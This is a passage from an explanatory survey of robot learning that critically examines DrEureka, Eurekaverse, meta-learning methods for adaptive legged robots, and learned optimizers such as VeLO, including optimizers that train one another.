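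| DrEureka | The full width of the tested bounds | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka | Cross-entropy search, started within the tested bounds | 1.46 | 5.00 |
| DrEureka | Bayesian optimization (BayRn) within the tested bounds | 1.28 | 4.00 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4 within the tested bounds, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4 within the tested bounds, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

The average of 1.66 is a fairer number to compare with the human design than the best policy's result. The researchers identified the best policy after testing all 16 configurations on the real track, but they tested only one human design. The top result of 16 tends to overstate how well that policy performs, because some of its lead may be luck.

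The reward seems to explain little of the gain. With the human ranges, switching from the human reward to GPT-4's raised the speed only from 1.32 to 1.35. Switching to GPT-4's ranges as well raised it to 1.66 on average. The comparison is complicated, though, because the human-designed policy had learned to follow commands for a series of speeds, with a curriculum that gradually raised the target, and the test used only one.

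#### Do the bounds matter?

Without bounds, GPT-4 saw only the names of the settings and a few short explanations, and the average speed fell to 0.09. Supplying the wide search ranges as bounds did not help, with an average of 0.08. So GPT-4 needed the test results rather than just any numerical bounds.

Fifteen of the 16 configurations produced jerky, dangerous movement, often tripping the robot's motor protection, and the researchers counted all of these as 0. The 0.09 average must therefore come from the one remaining configuration, which works out at about 1.4 metres per second over the full 5 metres. Without the tests, GPT-4 found a usable set of ranges only once in 16 tries.

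*DrEureka* also uses this failure to argue that GPT-4 had not simply memorized the human-designed ranges, which were available online in open-source code, since it could then have reproduced them without being given any bounds. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the researchers had added four joint properties, including stiffness and damping, that the original code did not randomize. A bad guess for one of these could have ruined a policy even if GPT-4 remembered all the other ranges.

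#### Does GPT-4's choice matter?

To measure what GPT-4 adds, DrEureka compares simulator ranges chosen by GPT-4 with ranges chosen at random within the same tested bounds, keeping everything else the same. The robot's average speed was 1.66 m/s with GPT-4's ranges and 0.98 m/s with the random ones.

Using the full width of every bound is a more demanding comparison because it requires no choice. It reached 1.43 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.45, which reduces GPT-4's average lead to 0.23 metres per second. Policies trained this way also used more torque in the hip motors on the real robot. DrEureka attributes this to the wide ranges, especially for friction, which force the policy to push harder than it needs to.

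DrEureka presents the full-width version as a stand-in for methods such as automatic domain randomization. The stand-in is imperfect because its ranges were at full width from the start of training.

#### Does feedback from the real robot do better?

The cross-entropy method and BayRn had an advantage over GPT-4 because they could use results from the real robot to choose what to try next. With the same budget of 16 configurations, the cross-entropy method reached 1.46 and BayRn reached 1.28. A cross-entropy search that started around the simulator's default values, without the tested bounds, scored 0.

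GPT-4's ranges were better here, but the cross-entropy method had only four rounds of four configurations to adjust the 26 endpoints of 13 ranges, which is very few for a numerical search. The result therefore supports a narrower claim, that GPT-4 makes better use of very few trials. DrEureka was also faster. It took 3 hours because all its policies could train in parallel, while the cross-entropy method took 10 hours and BayRn took 20. Both searches also had to run half-optimized policies on the real robot, which is risky with an untried task.

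### Checking the headline claims

*DrEureka* appeared at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2024, and three of its results are the ones that people usually repeat.

For running, the paper claims a 34% gain in speed and a 20% gain in distance over the human design "across various real-world evaluation terrains". The researchers tested the robot on the laboratory floor, on artificial grass, on a pavement and with socks on its feet. On the track, where no robot could score more than 5 metres, the best policy was 39% faster than the human design and went 20% farther, while the average policy was 26% faster and went 11% farther. The claimed 20% matches the best policy's distance gain on the track, but the 34% matches neither speed gain.

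The paper claims that DrEureka's policy rotated a cube "nearly 300% more" than the human-developed policy. In 20 seconds, the best DrEureka policy turned the cube 9.39 radians (about one and a half turns), and the human-developed policy turned it 3.24 radians (about half a turn). The DrEureka policy therefore turned the cube 2.9 times as far, or 190% more.

The average DrEureka policy rotated the cube 4.67 radians and held it for 16.3 seconds, while the human-designed policy never dropped it in the 20 seconds allowed. Someone who could train only one policy and had to avoid drops might reasonably prefer the human design.

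The yoga ball is the most striking demonstration, partly because nobody had prepared a reward or ranges for that task. In the laboratory, the robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds. A person held it by a strap to keep it within a safe area and catch it if it fell. The researchers write that they kept the strap parallel to the ground so that it gave no upward support, but it may still have limited how far the robot could drift sideways.

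The claim that the robot can balance for minutes is based on outdoor runs in which it kept going for more than four minutes on grass, pavements and wooden bridges, with its speed limited. These runs do not establish how often the policy can last that long. The project's website, *Language Model Guided Sim-To-Real Transfer* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), includes an uncut five-minute recording and several videos of the robot falling off.

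### What stayed fixed

DrEureka changes the reward and the simulator settings used in training without any information from the real robot's performance. GPT-4 gets records of simulated training while it writes the reward, but no feedback on the ranges it then proposes for the simulator settings. The project's website lists giving the language model feedback on real failures as future work, and some later agents do correct a simulator this way.

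People gave GPT-4 some real-world measurements. The cube prompt listed the real cube's mass as 0.046 kilograms, and GPT-4 chose a range of 0.04 to 0.05. For the yoga ball, the simulator used a neural network that other researchers had trained on recordings from real motors.

The ranges GPT-4 chose stayed fixed throughout training, even as the policy improved. *DrEureka* lists this as a limitation, along with the lack of an automatic way to choose among the 16 configurations. Their simulation scores aren't comparable because each policy is trained and scored in its own set of simulated worlds, so the researchers had to run all the policies on hardware and compare them there.

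People still wrote the safety instruction, defined success, listed the settings that GPT-4 could change, and picked the winning policy. As in Eureka, the language model's weights never changed.

### Eurekaverse: writing the terrain

A range of friction values can vary how slippery a floor is but can't add obstacles such as stairs. *Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Pennsylvania, used GPT-4o to write the training terrain, creating obstacle courses for a Go1 robot learning parkour. Each course is a short Python function that fills a 12-by-4-metre grid with ground heights and places eight goals along the way.

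This process has a feedback loop, unlike DrEureka's choice of ranges. In each of five rounds, eight policies train in parallel, each on its own set of courses. The system then tests all eight on every course written so far and selects the best. GPT-4o receives the code of the courses that trained the best policy, with statistics such as the number of goals reached and how often the feet landed too close to an edge. It writes new versions of those courses, and the next round mostly starts from the best policy's weights.

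GPT-4o has instructions to make a course harder if the robot reached more than 80% of the goals, easier if it reached fewer than 20%, and otherwise to write a different course of similar difficulty. Automatic domain randomization uses similar thresholds, but responds to them with a fixed step instead of a new program. Just over half of the generated courses pass an automatic check, which rejects code that crashes and courses with impossible climbs.

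Liang and colleagues tested the final policy on 20 types of simulated obstacle that they had not shown GPT-4o. It reached nearly two more goals per course than a policy trained on human-designed terrain, and did almost as well as a policy trained directly on the test courses.

The ablations suggest that the feedback is the reason. When GPT-4o always made the courses harder, without feedback on the robot's performance, performance rose at first and then declined as the courses became too hard for the policy. Training only on the first round's courses or only on the last round's also gave worse results. A large and varied set of courses without any adaptation was not enough either.

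The gains carried over to the real robot. It jumped gaps of up to 75 centimetres, longer than its body, and climbed boxes more than 50 centimetres high. The policy trained on human-designed terrain damaged the robot on the ramp, so the researchers stopped that part of the comparison early.

Writing the courses is a small part of the cost of a run, with about 15 dollars in language-model fees compared with 24 hours on eight graphics processors. The comparison with human-designed terrain doesn't include the time people spent designing it.

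The feedback in Eurekaverse comes only from simulation, and GPT-4o can change only the shape of the ground. People wrote the reward and the example courses, and friction, mass and motor strength varied separately from GPT-4o's programs. People also revised the outer loop. An earlier version brought back old courses on which the policy had made the most progress. The researchers removed that step after finding that they could get the same benefit by adjusting the rule that moves simulated robots between difficulty levels.

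## Can a robot learn the rule by which it adapts?

DrEureka's simulator ranges and Eurekaverse's obstacle courses affect a policy only during training. If a leg motor fails a month later, the robot can adapt only if something in its software changes while it walks. Engineers can write the rule for that change by hand or use a training process to find it.

The usual way to learn such a rule is meta-learning, which trains on many tasks so that learning a new one becomes faster or better. For a quadruped, every task might be "walk forward", but with different floor friction or a different disabled joint. Depending on the method, the robot ends up with good starting weights for further training, a network that adapts through its memory, or a rule that rewrites the network's connections as the robot moves.

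### A starting point for gradient descent

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. A loss measures the network's error, the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, a method that looks for starting weights from which one or a few such steps are enough to learn a new task.

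The inner loop takes one step on task i:

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here θ stands for the shared starting weights, Lᵢ for the loss on task i and α for the step size. The outer loop then looks for the θ that gives the lowest total loss after that step:

minimise Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′) over θ

It does this by gradient descent as well, with its own step size β:

θ ← θ − β∇Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

The gradient in the last formula is with respect to θ, the weights before the inner step. Since θᵢ′ already contains a gradient, the outer loop has to differentiate through it. In reinforcement learning the loss is the negative of the reward, so the system also needs new attempts with the adapted weights θᵢ′ to measure their reward.

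Finn and colleagues contrast MAML with earlier methods that learn the update rule. MAML learns the model's initial parameters and still updates them by ordinary gradient descent. Meta-training can also choose the step size α, but no other part of the rule.

A toy problem with a single weight x shows what each part contributes. Each task has a target c and the loss (x − c)², whose gradient is 2(x − c), so one gradient step with step size α multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − 2α.

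Suppose that α is 0.25, so each step halves the distance to the target, and that the training tasks have targets 1 and 5. From a start at 0, one step leads to 0.5 on the first task and 2.5 on the second, for a total loss of 6.5. From a start at 3, it leads to 2 and 4, for a total loss of 2. No other start gives a lower total, so MAML learns 3 as its starting point.

If meta-training also optimizes α, it will arrive at 0.5, which makes the factor zero. A single step then reaches the target from any starting point in every task of this form.

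If the loss is instead 4(x − c)², the gradient is 8(x − c), and the same step size of 0.5 multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − 4 = −3. With a target of 2 and a start at 0, the first step moves x to 8, which is 6 above the target, and the second moves it to 18 below. The rule was perfect for the tasks it was trained on, but on these steeper versions every step moves x farther from the target.

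Training on an equal mix of steep and shallow tasks helps only partly. If the starting distances are similar, the best single step size is about 0.13, which almost solves the steep tasks but leaves about 74% of the distance on the shallow ones. A learner with a memory could do better by taking a small trial step, checking how much the gradient changed, and using that change to choose the size of the next step.

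### A memory that does the adapting

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) train such a learner in *RL²*. The learner is a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers called the hidden state from one moment to the next. At each moment it receives the current observation, its previous action, the resulting reward and a flag that marks the end of an attempt.

The network makes several attempts at each task, keeping its hidden state between attempts and resetting it only when a new task begins. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all the attempts at a task. Exploring on the first attempt can therefore raise the total if it improves later attempts. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the hidden state changes.

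In one test, the network chose repeatedly among slot machines with unknown odds. With five machines and ten pulls, it won 6.7 times on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method proven optimal for a closely related problem. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it won 438.9 times, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. The network matched the Gittins index when Duan and colleagues trained it to imitate that method, so it was capable of the better strategy, but the slow outer algorithm had not found it.

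### A rule for changing connections

In both MAML and RL², training produces the weights that the robot starts with. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, start every run with random weights and let a learned rule turn them into a working policy. Hebbian plasticity is an idea from neuroscience in which a connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. Their version of the rule is

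Δw = η(A·oᵢ·oⱼ + B·oᵢ + C·oⱼ + D)

where w is the strength of the connection, and oᵢ and oⱼ are the activities of the neurons on its sending and receiving ends. The learning rate η and the coefficients A, B, C and D are different for every connection.

Suppose a connection has the invented values η = 0.1, A = 1, B = −0.2, C = 0 and D = 0.1. If the sending neuron's activity is 0.8 and the receiving neuron's is 0.5, the weight rises by 0.034. If the sending neuron's activity is −0.8 instead, the weight falls by 0.014. The same rule therefore produces different weights when the sensor readings differ, for example because a leg is damaged.

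For a simulated four-legged robot, the rule had 61,440 coefficients. An evolution strategy searched for them by trying 500 random variations per generation and shifting the coefficients towards the variations that made the robot walk farther. The network itself received no reward while the robot was walking. For comparison, the researchers used the same search to find fixed weights directly. The table gives average distances over 100 runs.

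| Robot body | Part of training? | Fixed weights | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | Yes | 1,604 | 1,051 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,431 | 1,019 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 68 | 452 |

With the evolved rule, the robot covered about a third less distance on familiar bodies but much more on the unfamiliar one. The rule turned random weights into a working gait in only 30 to 80 timesteps, and the robot recovered quickly when the researchers set a third of its weights to zero mid-run. However, the distances come from the best solutions of a single evolutionary run, and Najarro and Risi report that results on the unseen damage varied widely. They suspect that reliable generalization would require training on many kinds of damage.

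### Adapting weights on legged robots

Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of MAML on a small six-legged robot. They adapted a dynamics model, a network that predicts how the robot will move after a given command. A separate planner tried random command sequences in the model and picked the best one. An external computer ran the model and the planner and sent commands to the robot by radio ten times a second.

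The real robot collected the training data by moving at random for about 30 minutes each on carpet, styrofoam and artificial turf. Meta-training then optimized the model's weights so that one gradient step on the last moments of movement would improve its predictions for the next moments. During operation, the system took this gradient step at every timestep, planned with the adapted model, and restored the original weights before the next timestep.

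The adaptation made little difference on the three training terrains. Across 12 combinations of terrain and path, the robot followed the path more closely with the adaptive model in five and with an ordinary model in six, with one tie. The adaptive model clearly did better when the robot lost a leg, walked on a slope, pulled a load or received faulty position readings, none of which had occurred in training.

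A third model took the same kind of gradient step during operation, but started from weights that came from ordinary training, and it also did poorly in the unfamiliar conditions. So the gain came from the meta-learned starting point, and updating the model during operation was not enough by itself. The range of training tasks also mattered. In a simulated test with an arm, the model trained with the widest range of pushes did best, and the one trained with none did worst.

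Gradient steps work less well when the measurements are noisy. Two runs of the same walking policy can score very differently, because a small difference in how a foot lands changes the rest of the run. *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaced MAML's inner gradient step with a simple search. The search tries ten random variations of the policy's weights, keeps the best set found so far and repeats this five times. If bad luck makes the robot fall while testing a good candidate, the search loses that candidate for the round but can still choose from the others.

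They trained the starting weights in simulation and tested them on a Minitaur, a small quadruped. In one test they cut the supply voltage from 16.8 to 10 volts, below the training minimum of 14.8, and attached 500 grams to the robot's right side. These changes made it veer off course. After 50 attempts, or 150 seconds of walking, the robot's score had doubled and it walked much straighter. The search also increased the distance walked when tennis balls replaced the rubber feet.

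Before adapting, the policy did about as well as one trained with ordinary domain randomization, so the gain came from the search on the robot. With the same 50 attempts, gradient-based MAML did not improve in the voltage test and got worse with the tennis balls.

The search needed a score for every attempt, which came from a motion-capture system around the robot. The program that changed the weights ran on a workstation connected by cable. Song and colleagues designed the search rule by hand, and meta-training supplied only the starting weights.

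### Adapting without changing weights

A robot that is about to fall doesn't have time for 50 practice attempts. With Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), the robot instead updates an estimate of its surroundings within a fraction of a second.

Training has two stages, both in simulation. First, a policy learns to walk while it receives the true friction, payload, motor strength and terrain height, which a small network compresses from 17 numbers to eight. Then a second network, the adaptation module, learns to predict those eight numbers from the last half-second of movement. The simulator provides the correct values, so this is ordinary supervised learning. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second and the policy sends commands a hundred times a second.

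A policy that knew the friction could use the long stride from the earlier example wherever it was safe, instead of settling on one gait for every floor. The simulated results fit this account:

| What the policy knows about conditions | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| True values | 76.2% |
| Estimate from the adaptation module | 73.5% |
| Nothing (ordinary domain randomization) | 62.4% |
| Estimates of the physical values themselves | 56.5% |
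| Same policy with the adaptation module turned off | 52.1% |

The fair comparison is with domain randomization, which the module beats by 11 percentage points. The last row is a less fair comparison because its policy had learned to rely on an estimate, so switching the module off handicaps it. Estimating physical values such as friction directly worked worse than estimating a compressed version of them, probably because different values can produce the same movement, as in SimOpt's peg task.

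The real robot, a 12-kilogram Unitree A1, crossed an oily patch in 90% of runs and came down a flight of steps on a hiking trail in 70%, although its training had included no stairs. It also carried loads of up to 12 kilograms, twice the maximum in training, with a high success rate. With the adaptation module turned off, it rarely fell when carrying more than 8 kilograms, but it did not move forward. The indoor comparisons used only five trials per method.

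A recurrent network controlled OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand, with no separately designed adaptation module. It trained in simulations that automatic domain randomization made increasingly varied, and it was not given the true values of the randomized settings. Akkaya and colleagues tested in simulation whether the network had learned to adapt through its hidden state. They had the hand flip the cube 50 times, and after the 10th and 30th flips they cleared the hidden state, resampled the physics settings or disabled a joint.

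In all of these experiments the first flip took longest. The average time per flip eventually fell by roughly 1.6 seconds, to about 4 seconds, while the weights stayed fixed. To keep early failures from distorting the averages, the researchers counted only trials that reached 50 flips. The real hand could still turn and flip the cube while wearing a rubber glove or with several fingers tied together, but nobody measured how reliably.

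Akkaya and colleagues call this emergent meta-learning, a term they use narrowly to mean learning about the physics of the current world. Engineers have long called this online system identification. The hand did not become able to learn a new task.

### One policy for many bodies

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) applied the same principle to whole families of robots, training one walking policy on randomly generated two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots. The training included no exact model of any commercial robot. The policy receives no description of the body it controls, so it has to infer one from how the body responds.

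As in RL², training maximises the reward over several consecutive trials, and the memory carries over from one trial to the next. The memory is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It can use inputs from about the last 18 seconds in one configuration that Liu and colleagues describe.

They tested the policy in simulation on ten real robot designs. The score is the distance covered towards a goal, from 0 to 1.

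| Policy | Average over ten robots | TRON1 (two legs, no ankles) |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, immediately | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Told the body's dimensions, short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Recurrent network, same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Trained on that specific robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A longer record of the body's movements was thus more useful than a description of the body. The recurrent network in the fourth row is the same type Duan and colleagues used, so the kind of memory matters as well as the training.

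On hardware, the same policy controlled four Unitree robots, two of them humanoid, without any tuning. When the researchers locked a knee on a quadruped, it walked on the other three legs. When they locked the wheels of a wheeled quadruped, it switched to stepping. A robot could also fall in one trial and do better in the next. Training had not included a locked knee, but it had included large variations in mass, joint limits and motor control, so the fault somewhat resembled conditions the policy had trained on.

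In 2026 the approach spread to vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) describes a policy that was nearly perfect on normal hardware but failed almost every time when the motors had a constant bias or the joint sensors were slightly off. A separate network, the context encoder, reads recordings of the failed attempts and gives the policy a summary of the fault, which the system can update after another failure. This improved performance, and the extra data doesn't explain the improvement, because retraining the original policy on new data from the faulty hardware still gave poor results on most tasks.

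A policy can also learn the wrong thing from a memory of recent actions. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a VLA that receives a record of what the robot saw and did earlier in the same attempt. If the record covers only the last few moments, the model can predict the next action fairly well by copying the previous one, without learning much about the robot. The developers therefore drew the record from random points across the whole attempt.

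*RoboTTT* (2026) stores the robot's history in "fast weights", a part of the network that keeps changing while the robot works. This lets the policy use 8,000 timesteps of history without slowing down. After one video of a person doing a task, the robot succeeded in 6 of 10 trials, a small sample, while the baseline methods never succeeded. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes adaptation through context, which need not change a model's weights, from fine-tuning, which does. *RoboTTT* blurs this distinction because it stores the context in weights.

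### Does the robot learn to learn?

"Learning to learn" fairly describes meta-training, in which an outer loop produces a better way of adapting. The phrase is often applied to the finished robot as well, which is misleading because in each of the systems below, the rule for adapting was fixed by the time the robot started work.

| System | What changes during operation | What computes the change |
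|---|---|---|
| Nagabandi and colleagues | Weights of the dynamics model | Gradient descent |
| Song and colleagues | Policy weights | A hand-designed search |
| Kumar and colleagues | Eight numbers that describe conditions | A network with fixed weights |
| Liu and colleagues | The transformer's memory | The policy, with fixed weights |
| Najarro and Risi | Every connection in the network | An evolved rule with fixed coefficients |

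One way to test the claim is to give a robot many faults in a row and see whether it needs less experience to adapt to the later ones. The six-legged robot can't improve this way because the system restores its original weights at every timestep. LocoFormer can learn from a fall a few seconds ago, but its memory covers only 18 seconds, so a fall a minute ago makes no difference. The Minitaur could keep its adapted weights, but its next search would still try ten variations at a time with the same step size.

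Recurrent networks complicate this argument. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that RL² has an inner and an outer learning stage only in theory, because one network serves as both the policy and the learner. The hidden state could in principle store information about how to learn. In the toy problem with the two kinds of loss, a network that kept the steepness from one task could solve the next in a single step, and so adapt faster without any change to its weights. But RL² clears the hidden state when a new task begins, which would erase any such gain.

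Evolved plasticity is the hardest case to classify. Training produces a rule instead of a finished policy, and the robot uses that rule to build a new policy from random weights on every run. The update rule is one of the inputs to the training process A, and here a search algorithm found it instead of an engineer. Of these robots, this one is the best candidate for a robot that carries its own training process.

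Even so, the robot does not modify that process. The evolution strategy set the 61,440 coefficients before the run began, and they stay fixed while the robot walks. Without a reward, the network also receives no direct signal of whether a change in its connections has improved or worsened the walking.

Najarro and Risi suggest neuromodulation as a next step, in which some neurons would control how quickly other connections change. The network would then adjust its own learning rate during operation, which is closer to a robot modifying its own training. But evolution would still have fixed how those neurons respond, and any further layer of control would also need a fixed rule. Every program has some rule it does not change, so finding one doesn't show whether a system improves its own learning. The series of faults is a better test because it measures whether later adaptations take less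 experience.

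## What happens when the optimizer or the reinforcement-learning algorithm is itself learned?

The rule that Najarro and Risi evolved runs inside the robot's network as it walks. Ordinary training also has an update rule, which runs on the training computer, and researchers have tried to learn that one too. In this rule, the reinforcement-learning algorithm turns recorded attempts into a gradient, and the optimizer then sets how far to move each weight. Engineers normally take both from a software library and adjust a few numbers.

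### A network in place of Adam

Adam, from 2014, is the most common optimizer. For every weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and computes

change = −α · m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient is 0.2 at every step, m and √v are both 0.2 and the weight moves by the full α. If the gradient alternates between 0.2 and −0.2, √v is still 0.2 but m is close to zero, so the weight hardly moves. An engineer has to choose α, and often a schedule for lowering it during training.

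A learned optimizer replaces this formula with a small neural network U:

change = −U(gradient, running averages, other features; θ)

Here θ stands for the optimizer's own weights. An outer loop finds θ by training many other networks and adjusting θ until those networks reach a lower loss. These weights then stay fixed while a policy trains.

Like Adam, Optim4RL, introduced in *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), divides a value m by the square root of a value v and scales the result by a learning rate α. Adam computes m and v as running averages of the gradient and its square, while Optim4RL uses two small recurrent networks to compute them from the gradients seen so far. It forces m to have the same sign as the current gradient, so the networks can change the size of a step but can't reverse its direction. A person still sets α.

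In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) gave their optimizer much more freedom. For each block of weights, such as the connections in one layer, a recurrent network with 512 units takes in summary statistics, along with the training loss and the fraction of the training run completed. It outputs the weights of a tiny second network with four units per hidden layer, which computes the change for each individual weight. This saves computing time. For a policy with 100,000 weights in eight blocks, each training step runs the tiny network 100,000 times but the large one eight times.

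### Why the outer gradient is hard to compute

The outer loop searches for the θ that gives the lowest loss after the last training step, averaged over many tasks. In principle, it could follow the gradient of that loss with respect to θ, which requires differentiating through every training step.

The toy problem from the discussion of MAML shows what goes wrong. With the loss (x − c)², each step multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − 2α. Starting one unit away, the loss after 100 steps is (1 − 2α)²⁰⁰, and its derivative with respect to α is

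−400 · (1 − 2α)¹⁹⁹

At α = 0.25, this is about −5 × 10⁻⁵⁸, which is too small to be useful. At α = 1.1, it is about 2 × 10¹⁸, and a step of that size would move α far outside any sensible range. A real learned optimizer has the same problem in many more dimensions.

*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020) describes the outer loss as extremely non-smooth. Earlier researchers who differentiated through training had kept the runs short, sometimes to only 20 steps. But short runs favour the optimizer that lowers the loss fastest in those first steps, and it may do badly over 10,000.

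Evolution strategies avoid differentiating through the run. They add a small random vector to θ, subtract the same vector from θ, complete a training run with each version, and compare the results:

gradient ≈ average of [L(θ + σz) − L(θ − σz)] · z / (2σ)

L is the outer loss, z is the random vector and σ sets the size of the change. The computer needs only the losses from the two runs, so it doesn't have to store every intermediate step. Averaging over many random vectors also smooths the outer loss, so one extremely bad value of θ has less influence. However, a single pair of runs gives only a noisy estimate of the right direction, so the method needs a great many pairs. The 2020 project used 1,024 processors in parallel and about 6,000 training tasks.

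People still decide what the outer loop rewards. When the outer loop in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) rewarded low loss on the training data, the learned optimizer converged quickly, but the networks it trained did poorly on test data. Learned optimizers can also acquire biases that nobody programmed. Metz and colleagues tested their 2020 optimizer on the loss ½(x − y)², which is minimized wherever x = y. Adam went to the nearest minimum, while the learned optimizer drifted along the line x = y towards (0, 0), as if the loss included a penalty on large weights.

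### VeLO and its re-evaluation

VeLO is the largest of these optimizers. Training it took about four weeks and used 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips at a time, for a total of roughly 4,000 TPU-months. The tasks were all fairly small and included image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers. Every evaluation of θ ran a task to the end, and each outer update combined results from 10,000 to 40,000 tasks.

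Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks that resembled its training tasks. On about half of them, Adam with a tuned learning rate needed more than four times as many steps as VeLO to reach the same loss. On more than 85% of the tasks, a single run of VeLO beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of NAdamW, a relative of Adam.

VeLO was less reliable on unusual tasks. The full list of 109 tasks includes cases that the main comparison leaves out, such as training other learned optimizers. On this list, VeLO had a higher median speed-up than the heavily tuned NAdamW, 2.18 against 1.75. But VeLO failed almost completely on a few tasks. Its speed-up at the fifth percentile was 0.02, compared with 1.07 for NAdamW.

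In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO on four larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark. For each task, they set a target and measured how long each optimizer took to reach it. The hand-designed optimizers used default settings, without tuning for each task.

| Optimizer | Training targets reached in time | Validation targets reached in time |
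|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| NAdamW | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| VeLO | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| VeLO, told to expect 75% of the steps | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

VeLO led on validation targets, which measure performance on data that the network did not train on. This is odd, because VeLO's outer loop had rewarded low training loss. Several of these networks start to memorize their training data if they train for too long, and Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO benefited from reducing the training loss less effectively and taking fewer steps in the time allowed.

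They also dispute the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. A user has to specify in advance how many steps the run will last. With this set to the full number of steps, VeLO reached the training target on one task and missed it on another. With it set to 75% of that number, VeLO missed the first target and reached the second. An engineer would therefore have to try several values, much as with a learning rate.

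The two evaluations disagree partly because they used different tasks, and four tasks are too few to settle the matter. They also disagree on a task they share, a graph network that predicts the properties of molecules. It was the only one of six MLCommons tasks where VeLO did worse than tuned Adam in the developers' tests, but the only task where VeLO reached the lowest training loss in the independent tests. Details such as the length of the run and the settings of the competing optimizers evidently matter a lot. The compute used to train VeLO was supposed to be recovered through faster training on new tasks, and the independent results weaken that argument considerably.

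### Optimizers that train each other

A learned optimizer is a neural network, so another learned optimizer can train it. Evolution strategies only estimate a gradient, and some optimizer still has to apply it to θ. The 2020 project used a hand-designed optimizer for this step when training its learned optimizer, then used the finished learned optimizer to train a new one from scratch. The researchers compared this to the first time a programming-language compiler can compile its own source code.

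Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed the hand-designed optimizer altogether. They started with ten learned optimizers, all with random weights, and ran three nested loops:

1. In the innermost loop, a learned optimizer trains ordinary networks, such as image classifiers and small language models.
2. In the middle loop, another optimizer from the group updates the first one's weights, based on how well it trained those networks.
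3. In the outermost loop, a selection procedure decides which optimizers survive and which of them train which.

The selection procedure, population-based training, picked two optimizers at random about every three hours and tested both on 100 tasks. It kept the weights of the better one and the optimizer that had been training it. Half the time, it then assigned a different trainer, chosen at random from the group. It also had a 10% chance of changing the number of training steps between updates to 200, 300, 400 or 800.

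Selection probably matters most at the start. A random optimizer may move the weights in a useless direction even when the gradient is good, so the middle loop can't be relied on to make progress. But ten random optimizers aren't all equally bad, and comparing them on real tasks finds the better ones even if none works properly. The procedure also keeps the winner's trainer, so it favours optimizers that are good at training other optimizers as well as those that are good at training image classifiers.

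The experiment ran for ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores. At first the optimizers learned slowly or diverged, meaning that the weights they were updating grew uncontrollably. After several days they matched Adam with a single learning rate for all tasks. As they improved, they trained each other faster, and by the end they outperformed Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task.

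This is feedback from a learning rule to its own training, which none of the robots in the earlier sections had. Improvements in the optimizers at one stage helped produce improvements at the next. But each optimizer mostly trained the others, so the group trained itself as a whole.

It is less clear how far such feedback can go. Metz and colleagues report that training sped up over the ten days but make no claim about what further training would have added. Some acceleration was inevitable as the optimizers went from useless to competent. A harder test would be whether training keeps speeding up once the group is competent. It would also help to know how well the same optimizers would have done if Adam had trained them with the same computing budget. The published comparison with Adam uses the ordinary tasks, which came from the set the group had trained on.

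The VeLO project offers some evidence that a learned optimizer has limits when it trains other learned optimizers. On a small mixture of tasks, VeLO matched Adam at training a simple learned optimizer. When VeLO trained an optimizer with its own, more complex design on the same mixture, training diverged at first. Using four times as many tasks per update made training more stable, but VeLO still did worse than well-tuned Adam.

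Metz and colleagues then used VeLO to repeat its own training at full scale, on about 4,000 machines. The loss fell at first, but the run diverged after about 500 updates. VeLO did train the simpler 2020 design, which kept improving. The team concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach". They reported the failures to encourage further work and noted that the cost kept them from studying the full-scale case carefully.

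The optimizers that could train each other in 2021 had a simpler design than the one that failed to retrain itself in 2022. A more capable optimizer is also a more complicated network to train, and in this case the difficulty grew faster than the ability. This is only one comparison, but it shows why success in one round of self-training doesn't guarantee success in the next.

Even in the 2021 experiment, people set everything above the middle loop in advance. They wrote the selection procedure, chose the tasks and defined the score, and none of these changed during the ten days.

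### Learning the reinforcement-learning rule

An optimizer takes the gradient as given, but for a robot, the harder problem is often working out what the gradient should be. If a quadruped falls after 50 motor commands, the reinforcement-learning algorithm has to determine which of those commands to make less likely.

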